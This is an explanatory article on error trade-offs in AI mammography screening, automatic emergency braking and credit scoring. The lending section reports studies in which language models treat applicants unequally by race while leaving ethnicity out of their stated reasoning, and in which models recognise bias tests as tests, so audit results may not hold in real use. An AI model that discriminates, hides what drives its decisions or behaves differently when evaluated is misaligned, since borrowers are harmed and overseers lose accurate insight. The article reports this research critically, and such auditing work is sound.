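Much of the coverage claimed more than the trial showed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reported a 12% reduction in interval cancers, and a Barcelona radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) called it clinically relevant. But the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so chance could easily explain the difference. The trial gives good evidence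 that the software did not make interval cancers much more common, but only weak evidence that it made them rarer. The software group also had fewer aggressive interval cancers, 43 against 59, but Gommers and colleagues present this comparison as descriptive only.

The evidence on sensitivity is stronger. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers with the software and 73.8% without it, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Screening with the software found 76 more cancers and raised seven more false alarms. A change of threshold alone could not plausibly achieve this, so the software and radiologists working together had improved the trade-off between misses and false alarms.

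It is harder to say how much sensitivity improved. Screening and follow-up together found 420 cancers in the software group and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have made the true numbers about equal. Screening found 76 more cancers in the software group, but follow-up found only 11 fewer, leaving a difference of 65 within two years. Ordinary screening would probably have found some of these 65 in the next round. Others may be overdiagnosed, and chance may account for a few. If all 65 are left out, sensitivity in the software group drops to 77%.

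Hernström and colleagues argue that most of the additional cancers were worth finding. They were mainly small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the number of low-grade in situ tumours did not rise. However, 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. The next screening round should help show whether the software mostly found dangerous cancers early. If it did, fewer should turn up in the group screened with it.

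### What 1,000 women go through

Percentages such as 98.5% make false alarms sound rare. Converted to counts per 1,000 women screened, the trial's results look like this:

| Per 1,000 women | With software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 20.9 | 19.4 |
| Recalled, cancer found | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Recalled, no cancer (false alarms) | 14.6 | 14.5 |
| Interval cancers | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Readings by radiologists | 1,155 | 2,075 |

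About seven in ten women recalled with the software did not have cancer, compared with about three in four without it. This programme recalls unusually few women by international standards. In the German study, radiologists using the software recalled about 37 women per 1,000, of whom about 31 did not have cancer.

False alarms also add up over a lifetime. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to screening, every 18 months until they are 55 and every two years after that, for a total of about 20 invitations. If each screening carried the trial's 1.5% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, about a quarter of the women who always attended would have at least one. The real share will differ, because some women's breasts are consistently harder to read than others'.

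The clearest benefit was that radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the software group, a difference of more than 48,000. At the pace of 29 women an hour that Lyth and colleagues used, this comes to almost 1,700 hours of work.

Other programmes may not get the same results. The trial took place in one country, with one maker's X-ray machines and mostly experienced radiologists. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, so nobody can check whether the software worked equally well across those groups. They did compare results by breast density, which matters because dense tissue hides tumours. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that sensitivity in extremely dense breasts was 71.1% with the software and 60% without it.

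MASAI also tested only one version of one product, and the maker has since replaced that version. The software is supposed to give a score of 10 to a tenth of women, but only 7.2% of those in the trial got one. In the Norwegian data, 87.1% of the cancers found at screening scored 10 with the trial's version and 93.5% with the newer one. A hospital that copies the rule "two readers for a 10" with the newer software is therefore using a slightly different threshold from the one tested in the trial.

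### Trials since MASAI

A Spanish team let software clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist looking at them, so radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. Cancer detection rose by 15%, but recalls rose by almost as much, and the share of recalls that were correct stayed the same. Allegretto describes the results, published in March 2026, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

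If the programme had only loosened its threshold, that share should have fallen, because the additional recalls would have come from less suspicious cases. It stayed level, which suggests a better curve combined with a looser threshold. The women still had about 15% more false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm, and the EDITH planners' limit of two more recalls per 1,000 is one possible answer.

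EDITH has begun recruiting. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, it will include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites over three years. The trial compares the usual two readers with software that replaces the second reader, and with software that selects which women need a second reader, much as in MASAI. The organisers will randomly assign one approved product to each centre and compare results by ethnicity, which should fill two of the gaps in MASAI. British women are screened every three years, and the last participants are due to join in November 2028, so a full count of interval cancers cannot be ready before late 2031.

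## Automatic emergency braking: needless stops and missed hazards

In the Swedish screening trial, a radiologist spent about two minutes on a false alarm from the software, so a low threshold made sense. But an automatic brake acts before anyone can check its alarm. The car may hit whatever is ahead if it fails to brake, or be hit from behind if it brakes for nothing.

### Rare emergencies and constant decisions

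Emergencies are also far rarer on the road than cancers are in a screening programme, and the software makes decisions continuously while the car is moving. Suppose a car meets one true emergency every 50,000 miles and always brakes for it, but also brakes needlessly once every 10,000 miles (both figures are invented). Over 50,000 miles, five of its six activations are false.

Software with this record still has a specificity of about 99.99999%. At an average of 30 mph and ten assessments a second, as before, it makes 60 million assessments in 50,000 miles, and five of them lead to needless braking. But a driver who covers 12,500 miles a year would have a needless stop roughly every ten months and a useful one every four years. For nine in ten activations to be correct, false ones would have to become 45 times rarer, or one in 450,000 miles.

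It is worth accepting five needless stops to avoid one collision if the collision is more than five times as bad as a needless stop, as it surely is on an empty road. But with a truck close behind, a needless stop may be as bad as the collision it was meant to prevent. The best threshold for braking therefore depends partly on the traffic behind, which a forward-facing camera and radar cannot detect.

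Software can reduce false alarms by waiting until several assessments in a row agree. But at 100 km/h, a car travels more than eight metres during a 0.3-second wait, and longer waits can be disastrous. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a built-in one-second delay before emergency braking.

The danger from behind depends on how much speed the car loses. If the following driver reacts after a delay and then brakes equally hard for equally long, the gap between the vehicles shrinks by

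gap lost = speed lost × reaction delay

If the following driver brakes 1.5 seconds after the car ahead, the gap between them shrinks by about 10 metres when the car ahead slows by 15 mph, and by about 44 metres when it stops completely from 65 mph. A driver following one second behind at 65 mph has a gap of 29 metres, which is enough in the first case but not in the second.

### Teslas that slowed for nothing

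In late 2021, a growing number of Tesla owners complained to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, that their cars had slowed sharply on open highways for no visible reason, a problem that became known as phantom braking. NHTSA had 99 complaints by the end of that year and 314 by February 16, 2022, when it opened investigation PE22002. The investigation covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. NHTSA closed it on June 29, 2026, without any action by Tesla (NHTSA, 2026).

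A car at highway speed typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, and the cars did not stop or leave their lanes. Investigators identified no collisions and concluded that the slowdowns had not brought following vehicles close enough to cause one.

Some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with a design change in mid-2021, when the company stopped using radar and began to rely on cameras alone. A connection is plausible, because a shadow can look like an obstacle in a camera image but returns no radar echo. However, the timing is weak evidence of a cause, and radar also produces false alarms, for example from metal signs and bridges.

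Tesla released two software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. Complaints later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 up to the closing date. The updates may well have helped, but publicity also affects how many people complain. NHTSA noted that complaints had coincided with a recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage. Some owners may also have got used to the problem or sold their cars.

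The case provides little evidence about automatic emergency braking. The fault appeared only when the driver was using adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for traffic ahead, or one of the more advanced Tesla functions that include it. NHTSA classes adaptive cruise control as separate from emergency braking, which stays active whether or not cruise control is on and sounds a warning when it intervenes. The agency closed the case because there was little demonstrated hazard to drivers, but said it was not ruling out a safety defect.

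### Daimler's trucks

NHTSA is also investigating emergency braking itself in about 250,000 Freightliner Cascadia and Western Star 5700 trucks from model years 2017 to 2022. Drivers reported that the trucks braked with no apparent obstruction ahead. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation in May 2023 and upgraded it in October 2025 to an engineering analysis, the more thorough stage, numbered EA25006 (NHTSA, 2025).

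| | Tesla cars (PE22002) | Daimler trucks (EA25006) |
|---|---|---|
| Function under investigation | Adaptive cruise control | Automatic emergency braking |
| Vehicles | 695,000 | About 250,000 |
| Reports, without duplicates | About 25,900 | 347 |
| Reports per 1,000 vehicles | 37 | 1.4 |
| Reports involving a crash | 0 | 24 |
| Reports alleging an injury | 0 | 13 |
| Reports of a death | 0 | 1 |
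| Usual loss of speed | 10 to 20 mph | 5 mph, according to Daimler |

Tesla owners reported needless braking about 27 times as often per vehicle, but only the truck reports included crashes. Part of the difference may arise because Tesla owners had read about phantom braking in the news, whereas a trucking company may not bother to report a brief slowdown that caused no damage. The truck reports also only "may relate" to the alleged defect, so investigators have not established that false braking caused all 24 crashes, or the death.

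Daimler told the agency that the vast majority of false activations were very short and slowed the truck by 5 mph. These sound milder than the Tesla cases, and the danger probably comes from the rest. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in a truckers' magazine, reports that some false activations brought a truck to a complete stop in its lane. By the formula above, a full stop from 65 mph takes 13 times as much of the following driver's gap as a 5 mph slowdown. A few full stops could therefore cause most of the harm, even if nearly all activations were trivial.

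The investigators also compared three versions of Daimler's Detroit Assurance braking system with a rival, Wabco's OnGuard. The three versions had similar failure rates, but trucks of the same models and years with OnGuard had a significantly lower rate of claims. These trucks can therefore have automatic brakes without as much false braking as Detroit Assurance produced. OnGuard may be better at telling obstacles from harmless objects, or it may have a stricter threshold for braking and miss more real hazards. Claims about false braking don't include missed hazards, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

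Truckers have told regulators that overpass shadows and guardrails on curves have set off false activations. Lewie Pugh, an official of a truck drivers' association, told a House committee in 2024 that results from cars do not carry over to trucks, because loads differ in weight and in how they move. Liquid in a tanker shifts, for instance. Heavy trucks also need more distance to stop, so their software has to decide earlier, with less evidence.

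### What the brakes still miss

Twenty car makers promised in 2016 to put automatic emergency braking on nearly all their US vehicles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which tests vehicles, announced in December that they had now done so even for the heaviest pickups and vans in the agreement (*Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment*, 2026). IIHS estimated in 2020 that the technology halves front-to-rear crashes, and in 2022 that it reduces crashes with pedestrians by 25 to 27%.

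About half of the front-to-rear crashes and three quarters of the pedestrian crashes would therefore still happen. In some of them the software does not detect the hazard at all. In others it detects the hazard too late to prevent the crash and only makes the impact less severe. Late braking of this kind is a miss if the aim was to avoid a collision, but it may still save a life.

A car could meet the terms of the voluntary agreement and still brake poorly at higher speeds and in the dark. According to NHTSA, the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen in crashes at speeds above 40 km/h, which the agreement did not cover. In 2019, 77% of pedestrian deaths occurred in the dark.

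### The US standard

To close this gap, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127) in May 2024, as a 2021 law had required. The standard applies to cars, vans, pickups and other vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, so it doesn't cover Daimler's trucks. The agency estimated that each year the standard would save at least 362 lives, prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries, and cost $354 million. It expected most vehicles to need only new software and about 5% to need an added radar.

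Automatic emergency braking must work at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent, and between 10 and 73 km/h for a pedestrian. In track tests, the car must also avoid any contact with a dummy vehicle at up to 80 km/h if the driver does nothing, and at up to 100 km/h if the driver brakes too gently. It must likewise avoid pedestrian dummies at speeds of up to 65 km/h, depending on the scenario, and some of these tests take place in darkness.

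Automatic braking is harder at high speeds because the car must start braking earlier. At a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 80 km/h must begin full braking 31 metres from a stationary vehicle, 1.4 seconds before it would hit it. In ordinary traffic, a vehicle that far ahead may be about to turn off, or the driver may be about to steer around it. A system that always brakes in time will therefore sometimes brake when waiting would have shown that there was no need.

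The standard also has two tests for false activation, both at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover holes in roadworks. The plate reflects radar strongly. In the other, the car drives between two parked cars. The car fails the test if its automatic braking adds more than 0.25 g of deceleration to the driver's own braking. That is about 2.5 metres per second squared, or roughly a third of full braking.

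A car can slow noticeably and still pass. Losing 10 mph over three seconds, at the mild end of what Tesla drivers described, is a deceleration of only 0.15 g, while losing 15 mph in two seconds is 0.34 g and would fail. The limit roughly matches the danger to the vehicle behind, which is greater when the car brakes hard.

These tests can catch a system that brakes for every steel plate, and anyone can repeat them, which helps meet the US legal requirement that safety standards be objective. They cannot measure how often a car brakes needlessly on the road, because they include no overpass shadows or guardrails on a curve, and a few runs cover almost no distance. To be 95% confident that false activations are rarer than one in 10,000 miles, a tester would need to drive about 30,000 varied miles without one. Showing that they are rarer than one in 450,000 miles would take 1.35 million miles.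 NHTSA considered requiring manufacturers to document their design process or store data on activations instead, but kept the track tests. Stored data could have given a closer estimate of the real rate.

### The manufacturers' objection

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large car makers, argues that the technology cannot reliably avoid every contact in these tests. It asked NHTSA to permit impacts at up to 10 km/h and to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five out of seven runs. NHTSA rejected both requests in November 2024.

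The five-in-seven rule would have been a large concession. A car that hits the target in one run out of ten would pass under that rule 97% of the time, but would complete seven runs without contact only 48% of the time. The Alliance's reason was that performance varies. In the agency's own tests of three vehicles at 16 to 40 km/h, the time to collision at which the brake came on varied by at least 0.15 seconds. A car travelling at 40 km/h covers 1.7 metres in that time, so a manufacturer that wants to pass every time has to make the car brake earlier than it usually needs to.

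The Alliance also pointed out that only one vehicle in the agency's 2023 research avoided hitting the lead vehicle at every speed and in every scenario, and it did not do so on every run of the hardest test. The Alliance objected in particular to a test in which the lead car brakes while both cars are travelling at 80 km/h, as little as 12 metres (about half a second) apart.

NHTSA replied that the successful vehicle cost less than the market average and that its maker had not designed it to meet the standard. The share of vehicles that avoided a stationary target in every IIHS run at 70 km/h had risen from 10% for the 2023 model year to 56% for 2024. The agency added that the law lets it set standards that force manufacturers to improve their technology, and that manufacturers are responsible for controlling variation between cars of the same model.

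The reply deals better with whether cars can pass the tests than with how manufacturers might get them to pass. A manufacturer cannot sell a car that fails a no-contact test, but the false-activation tests cover only two scenes. Engineers who are unsure where to set the threshold for braking therefore have a reason to make the car brake more readily. Better sensors and software could reduce both needless stops and missed hazards, but a manufacturer that runs out of time can still lower the threshold. Drivers who dislike the result will have no simple remedy, because the standard forbids a switch whose only purpose is to turn automatic braking off.

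John Bozzella, who heads the Alliance, says that without substantial changes the standard will make cars unpredictable and erratic to drive, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters report in French. The incentive he describes is real, but nobody has shown how large its effect would be. Showing that would require comparing false-activation rates per mile between cars that meet the standard and cars that do not.

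The Alliance sued in January 2025 to overturn the standard. The court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

### The proposal to wait until 2031

On November 24, 2026, the agency proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 1, 2029, to September 1, 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The proposal would also clarify how much test speeds may vary and add a procedure for checking that a car detects a fault in its own braking system.

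NHTSA's main evidence for the two-year extension is preliminary testing of 2025 models, which had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, said the technology had progressed less than expected. In the notice, which Land Line quotes, the agency doubts whether the fleet can comply in time and worries that the law could bar some vehicles from sale.

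Two years earlier, the same agency had cited the rise from 10% to 56% as a sign that the 2029 deadline was practicable. The two findings are compatible, since IIHS ran its test at 70 km/h and the new difficulties appeared at high speed and in low light. But the announcement gives no pass rates, so it is hard to tell how far the 2025 models fell short. The results for those models also date from several years before the deadline, so they are weaker evidence of where the industry will stand in 2029.

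In Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), the group's president, Cathy Chase, called the delay unnecessary. She said the 2024 rule gave manufacturers more than five years to comply and that 90% of new cars have some form of automatic braking. She also found it odd to delay the standard while the government speeds up approval of self-driving vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking. The National Consumers League (2026) criticised the proposal as well.

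The 90% figure does not resolve the agency's doubts, because equipping a car with automatic braking is much easier than making it pass the new tests. A better argument against delay is that it could lead to more deaths. The agency's estimate of 362 lives saved a year appears to refer to the lives that one year's new vehicles would save over their lifetimes. If so, two years of vehicles below the standard could mean about 720 more deaths, though fewer if many cars met it early. The extra time might also prevent some crashes caused by needless braking, but the agency has not estimated how many.

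The legal deadline remains 2029 unless NHTSA issues a final rule that changes it, but several headlines, including the agency's own, treated the delay as settled. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reported that the deadline had already moved. The public comment period runs for 60 days from the proposal's official publication and will close in late January 2027 at the earliest. NHTSA is asking for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking, among other things.

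## Why errors fall more heavily on some groups

A false-alarm rate per mile or per thousand women is an average, so it can hide large differences between groups. A credit score may predict poorly for someone who has only ever had one card, and a camera may detect a child later than it detects an adult. Prejudice causes some of these differences, but others arise without it, even in software that receives no information about race, age or sex.

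### Noise and bias

Noise is error that makes some scores too high and others too low. Bias is error in one direction. Suppose 100 borrowers each have a 10% risk of default. A noisy system might score 50 of them at 5% and the other 50 at 15%, which is right on average. A biased system might score all 100 at 15%. Scores can be biased in this sense for reasons other than prejudice. For example, one health algorithm underestimated how sick Black patients were because it used patients' past costs as a stand-in for illness.

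Noise tends to cancel out over repeated attempts, but bias does not. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven large language models, the technology behind chatbots, on questions that loan officers ask about bank statements, using two different sets of documents for each question. A wrong answer on one set made a wrong answer on the other 3 to 10.7 times as likely, depending on the model. Independent errors would have given a ratio of 1. Part of the pattern may only reflect differences in difficulty, since a model that guesses at hard questions will also fail the same ones repeatedly.

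Another of their tests gives clearer evidence of bias. They added deposits that differed only in the sender's name and asked the models which ones could be of foreign origin. The models flagged 15.7% of deposits with English names and 74.0% of those with non-English names. Four of the models flagged the deposit in all 120 cases where the name was Arabic, Hindi or Chinese. A lender that relied on these answers would question some customers' deposits far more often than others', and asking the model again would not correct the disparity.

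### How noise alone leads to denials

Suppose the average applicant has a 10% risk of default and a lender denies anyone above 6%. Two applicants each have a credit record that, taken at face value, indicates a 4% risk. One record covers 15 years and a dozen accounts, and the other covers a single card opened last year. An unusually good record is partly luck, especially if it is short, so the lender's best estimate lies somewhere between the record and the average:

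estimate = average + weight × (signal − average)

If the long record deserves a weight of 80%, the estimate is 10 − 0.8 × 6 = 5.2%, and the lender approves the loan. If the short record deserves a weight of 40%, the estimate is 10 − 0.4 × 6 = 7.6%, and the lender denies it. The weight depends on how noisy the signal is:

weight = variance of true risk ÷ (variance of true risk + variance of noise)

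The variance of the noise is a quarter that of true risk when the weight is 80%, and 1.5 times that of true risk when the weight is 40%.

The lender's estimate for the second applicant is well calibrated, because among many people with equally short records and 4% signals, 7.6% would default. But some of those people are as safe as the first applicant and have no way to prove it. Someone with such a short record can at best reach the cut-off, because even a signal of 0% gives an estimate of exactly 6%. With a long record, any signal below 5% is enough to do better than the cut-off.

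Noise can also help applicants with bad records. If the cut-off were 14%, the average applicant would pass. A signal of 16% would then give an estimate of 14.8% and a denial if the signal had a weight of 80%, but an estimate of 12.4% and an approval if the weight were 40%. So with a noisier score, more applicants get the decision, approval or denial, that lenders would make for the average applicant.

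### Thin credit files

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured this effect in the US mortgage market. They linked the credit reports of 50 million anonymous consumers with property records and a marketing database, and inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses. They defined default as falling at least 90 days behind on a non-mortgage debt within two years, which can be observed even for people whose mortgage applications were rejected.

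VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, ranked the risks of minority applicants less accurately than those of other applicants. The area under its ROC curve was 7% lower for minority applicants, and 9% lower for people in the bottom quarter of incomes than for everyone else.

Blattner and Nelson tested whether the scoring formula caused the gap, since a model trained mostly on White borrowers might fit others badly. They built their own models from as many as 219 items in the credit reports. Training a separate model for each group did not noticeably narrow the gap, nor did giving the groups equal weight, even with advanced machine learning.

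The records themselves mattered much more. The area under the curve was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Scores were also less accurate for people who had defaulted before or had held few types of loans. These differences in the files accounted for about half of the accuracy gap between groups. The rest was concentrated among people with no past default. Their incomes may be less stable, or their lenders may not report missed payments.

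Blattner and Nelson then simulated a market in which credit scores were equally precise for everyone. To find out how risky applicants near the cut-off were, they studied loans made shortly before examiners check whether banks serve poorer areas. Banks lend more freely in that period, and the extra loans go to people they would otherwise have refused. In the simulation, the approval rate for minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points, which closed about half of the approval gap. Nearly half of the increase came from people who would have qualified if lenders had known their true risk.

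Low-income applicants gained only 0.8 points, partly because more precise scores also identified risky borrowers whom lenders had been approving by mistake. Blattner and Nelson's evidence on borrowers near the cut-off is also weaker for low-income applicants.

The minority result fits the arithmetic above. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise in minority applicants' scores has 2.2 times the standard deviation of the noise in other applicants' scores. With the same spread of true risk, that would lower a weight of 80% to about 45%, and the applicant with the 4% signal would get an estimate of 7.3% and a denial. Only about 35% of minority applicants in their data got a mortgage, so most were on the side of the cut-off where noise hurts. (They counted an application as rejected if no mortgage followed within nine months, which includes people who changed their minds.)

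The 8-point gain is simulated. It comes from a model in which lenders know how noisy each applicant's score is, competition leaves them no profit, and differences in true risk stay the same. If the model is roughly right, a cleverer formula will do little for people with thin files, but more data about them could help a lot. Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter, for example, now considers rent payments. Without such data, someone with a thin file can be refused credit and so never get the chance to build a fuller credit history.

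### How much of the denial gap does risk explain?

Noise can produce unequal denials even if lenders treat identical applications alike. The news organisation The Markup tried to determine from public records whether they do. Its reporters analysed 2.4 million applications from 2019 for home-purchase mortgages without government insurance (Martinez, 2021, *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data*). They held 17 variables constant, including income, debts relative to income, and the size of the loan relative to the property's value.

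They reported that the odds of denial were 1.8 times as high for Black applicants as for similar White applicants, 1.7 times as high for Native American applicants, 1.5 times for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, and 1.4 times for Latino applicants. Odds are the chance of denial divided by the chance of approval. If lenders deny 8% of White applicants, odds 1.8 times as high mean that they deny 13.5% of similar Black applicants, which is 1.7 times the rate. The gap between the ratio of odds and the ratio of rates grows as denials become more common.

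Lenders objected that the analysis left out credit scores and credit histories, which they are legally required to consider. According to Inman's *Deep dive into mortgage data claims glaring racial disparities* (2021), the Mortgage Bankers Association added that regulators do not treat denial gaps in these data as decisive. The missing scores are a serious weakness. Among applicants for the standard type of conventional loan, the median score of Black applicants was 35 points below that of White applicants, so at least part of the denial gap probably reflects credit history. But the objection does not show that the gap would disappear if credit were taken into account. The Markup could not have tested that because, for privacy reasons, the government does not publish the scores it collects.

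Bhutta and colleagues used confidential records, including credit scores, for nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants, a gap of about 9 percentage points before rounding. Among applicants with the same recommendation from the underwriting software, the gap was 4.3 points. It shrank to 2 points among those who also had the same lender and similar credit scores, debts, down payments and incomes. The remaining gaps for Asian and Hispanic applicants were 1.4 points and 1 point. A well-known study of lending in the early 1990s had found a remaining gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

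Unequal treatment may not explain the last 2 points either. Among applicants with similar records, the race-blind software recommended approval for Black applicants 1.5 points less often, so it must have used information missing from the records, such as savings. Lenders that were stricter with White applicants also had larger unexplained gaps, and the least strict had almost none. Strict rules about unrecorded risks would produce this pattern.

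*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, a paper accepted by *AEA Papers and Proceedings*, finds larger disparities. It reports approval gaps between minority borrowers and otherwise identical White borrowers, even at the same bank and with the same loan officer. The gaps are smaller where lenders use automated underwriting. As in any such comparison, the borrowers are known to be identical only in the characteristics the researchers could observe.

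Bhutta and colleagues give good evidence that unequal treatment of similar files explains little of the denial gap. They deliberately leave open whether the files describe everyone equally well. If a lender denies someone because of a low credit score, they count the denial as explained, even if the score is low only because the person has a thin credit record. Lenders can therefore apply the same rules to everyone, as Bhutta and colleagues mostly find, and still turn down more borrowers in one group who would have repaid, as Blattner and Nelson find.

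### Language models as underwriters

An experimenter can avoid the problem of missing variables by changing only the race on an application, which is easy to do with language models. Lenders do not normally let a general-purpose model decide on a mortgage, but some already use such models to help loan officers. These models can read names and other clues that ordinary underwriting software never receives.

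Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real loan applications and made six versions of each, one for every combination of two races and three credit scores. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. It recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for White applicants with otherwise identical applications, about the same effect as lowering a White applicant's credit score by 120 points. Among applicants with low credit scores, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points. The model also suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants.

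When only the applicant's name suggested race, the approval gap was 1.3 percentage points. In the version that stated race, adding the instruction to "use no bias" removed the approval gap and cut the interest-rate gap by 60%. Most of the seven other models tested also treated Black applicants worse, although Meta's two models approved nearly everyone.

Those models date from April 2024 or earlier. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) found racial gaps in freely downloadable models from about the same time, and warned that an instruction in the prompt may only hide the bias. A study of later models makes that warning more plausible. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave three open models 1,500 pairs of mortgage files that differed only in the applicant's name. The decisions showed no racial gap, but the two versions of a file still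 produced different activity inside the models, which could influence a decision under altered conditions.

In the newest models, the gap is often reversed. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, asked 18 models to rate applications for a $10,000 consumer loan from 0 to 100. Black applicants scored an average of 0.94 points higher than White applicants with identical finances. Of the eight combinations of race, sex and education, White men without a degree scored lowest, 2.94 points below Black women with a degree. Not every model followed this pattern; Claude Sonnet 5 rated Black applicants lower than White applicants.

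A gap in scores on this scale is not the same as a gap in approval rates. If a lender approved everyone who scored above 60, the gap might not change any decisions. Every applicant also had the same respectable finances, whereas Bowen and colleagues found the largest gaps among weaker applicants.

Reading a model's explanation is a poor way to detect such effects. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 6 percentage points more often when the file gave a minority ethnicity, but mentioned ethnicity in only 1.7% of its written reasoning.

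The design of a bias test can affect the result as much as the model being tested. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, changing only the applicant's name. None of the 36 comparisons they had planned in advance showed a reliable gap after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, chance alone would produce about two apparent gaps at the usual 5% threshold. Being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic difference they measured. The models identified obvious tests as tests nearly every time, so good results in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

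These experiments used different loans, prompts and signals of race, so they do not measure a steady trend from 2024 to 2026. But they give a lender no reason to assume that a new model has the same bias as the old one, or no bias. The lender has to test the model it uses, with its own prompts and the kind of information in its files.

### Why the error rates cannot all be equal

A lender's errors may fall more heavily on some groups even if it treats everyone equally and has equally good data on them. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, gave false alarms to Black defendants nearly twice as often as to White defendants. The company behind the score replied that its alarms were about equally reliable for both groups. Both statements were broadly true. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that when two groups have different recorded rates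 of reoffending, a score whose alarms are equally reliable for both will generally have different error rates for each.

Let p be a group's base rate and PPV the positive predictive value. The false-alarm rate, FPR, is the share of harmless cases that get an alarm, and the miss rate, FNR, is the share of dangerous cases that get none. In any group,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting cases. Correct alarms make up p × (1 − FNR) of all cases, and there are on average (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms for each correct one. Multiplying these two quantities gives false alarms as a share of all cases, and dividing the result by the share of harmless cases, 1 − p, gives the false-alarm rate.

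Suppose a system screens two groups of 1,000 borrowers, with default rates of 10% and 20%. In both groups, it flags 60% of future defaulters, and half of the borrowers it flags would default. In the 10% group, it correctly flags 60 borrowers and wrongly flags 60 of the 900 who would repay, or 6.7%. In the 20% group, it correctly flags 120 and wrongly flags 120 of the 800 who would repay, or 15%. A borrower who would repay is therefore more than twice as likely to be turned down in the riskier group.

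The lender can equalise the false-alarm rates, but then something else has to differ:

| | 10% base rate | 20%, unequal false-alarm rate | 20%, unequal predictive value | 20%, unequal miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 6.7% | **15%** | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 50% | **69%** | 50% |
| Miss rate | 40% | 40% | 40% | **73%** |

All three rates can match across groups only when the base rates are equal, or in special cases such as a system that never raises a false alarm. In 2016, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores rather than yes-or-no alarms. Unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, a score that is calibrated in both groups must differ between them in its average for dangerous cases, its average for harmless cases, or both.

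The formula does not depend on software, so a human loan officer faces the same limit. But the limit does not justify every gap. If one group's scores are noisier, its errors can be worse even when the base rates are equal, and better data can reduce that part of the gap.

### Which equality matters?

People who want alarms to be equally reliable argue that scores should be calibrated, so that a score of 9% means a 9% risk in every group, and that the same cut-off should then apply to everyone. If errors do the same harm in each group, a single cut-off also minimizes total harm. Setting a different cut-off for one group means rejecting some applicants who are safer than others the lender accepts, and US law forbids lenders to use race in this way. But calibration is a weak standard, because a lender could meet it perfectly by giving every member of a group the group's average risk as a score,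 and might then deny every sound borrower in the riskier group.

Supporters of equal false-alarm rates argue that sound borrowers should face the same risk of being wrongly denied a loan, whichever group they belong to. In the example, that risk is 15% in one group and 6.7% in the other. However, the rate also depends on who else applies. If 400 people with spotless records joined the riskier group and all got loans, its false-alarm rate would fall from 15% to 10%, although the same 120 people would still be wrongly denied. Lenders also cannot observe this rate directly because of selective labels.

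Some people go further and call for equal approval rates, arguing that recorded risk partly reflects past injustice. Discrimination by employers, for instance, can leave someone with late payments on their credit report. However, default harms borrowers too, so a looser cut-off for approval can hurt the people it is meant to help. US law has allowed some challenges to unequal results under the theory of disparate impact, though the rules have recently changed.

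No formula can settle which of these positions is right, but the cause of a gap often matters more than which error rate it appears in. If noisy data causes the gap, better data can reduce both false alarms and misses for the affected group without harming anyone else. If base rates differ between groups, the sensible choice depends on what happens to people who are flagged. Unequal false alarms deserve the most attention in lending, where a flag can lead to a denied loan, while unequal misses are the greater worry in medicine, where a flag usually leads to care.

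### Missed disease and missed pedestrians

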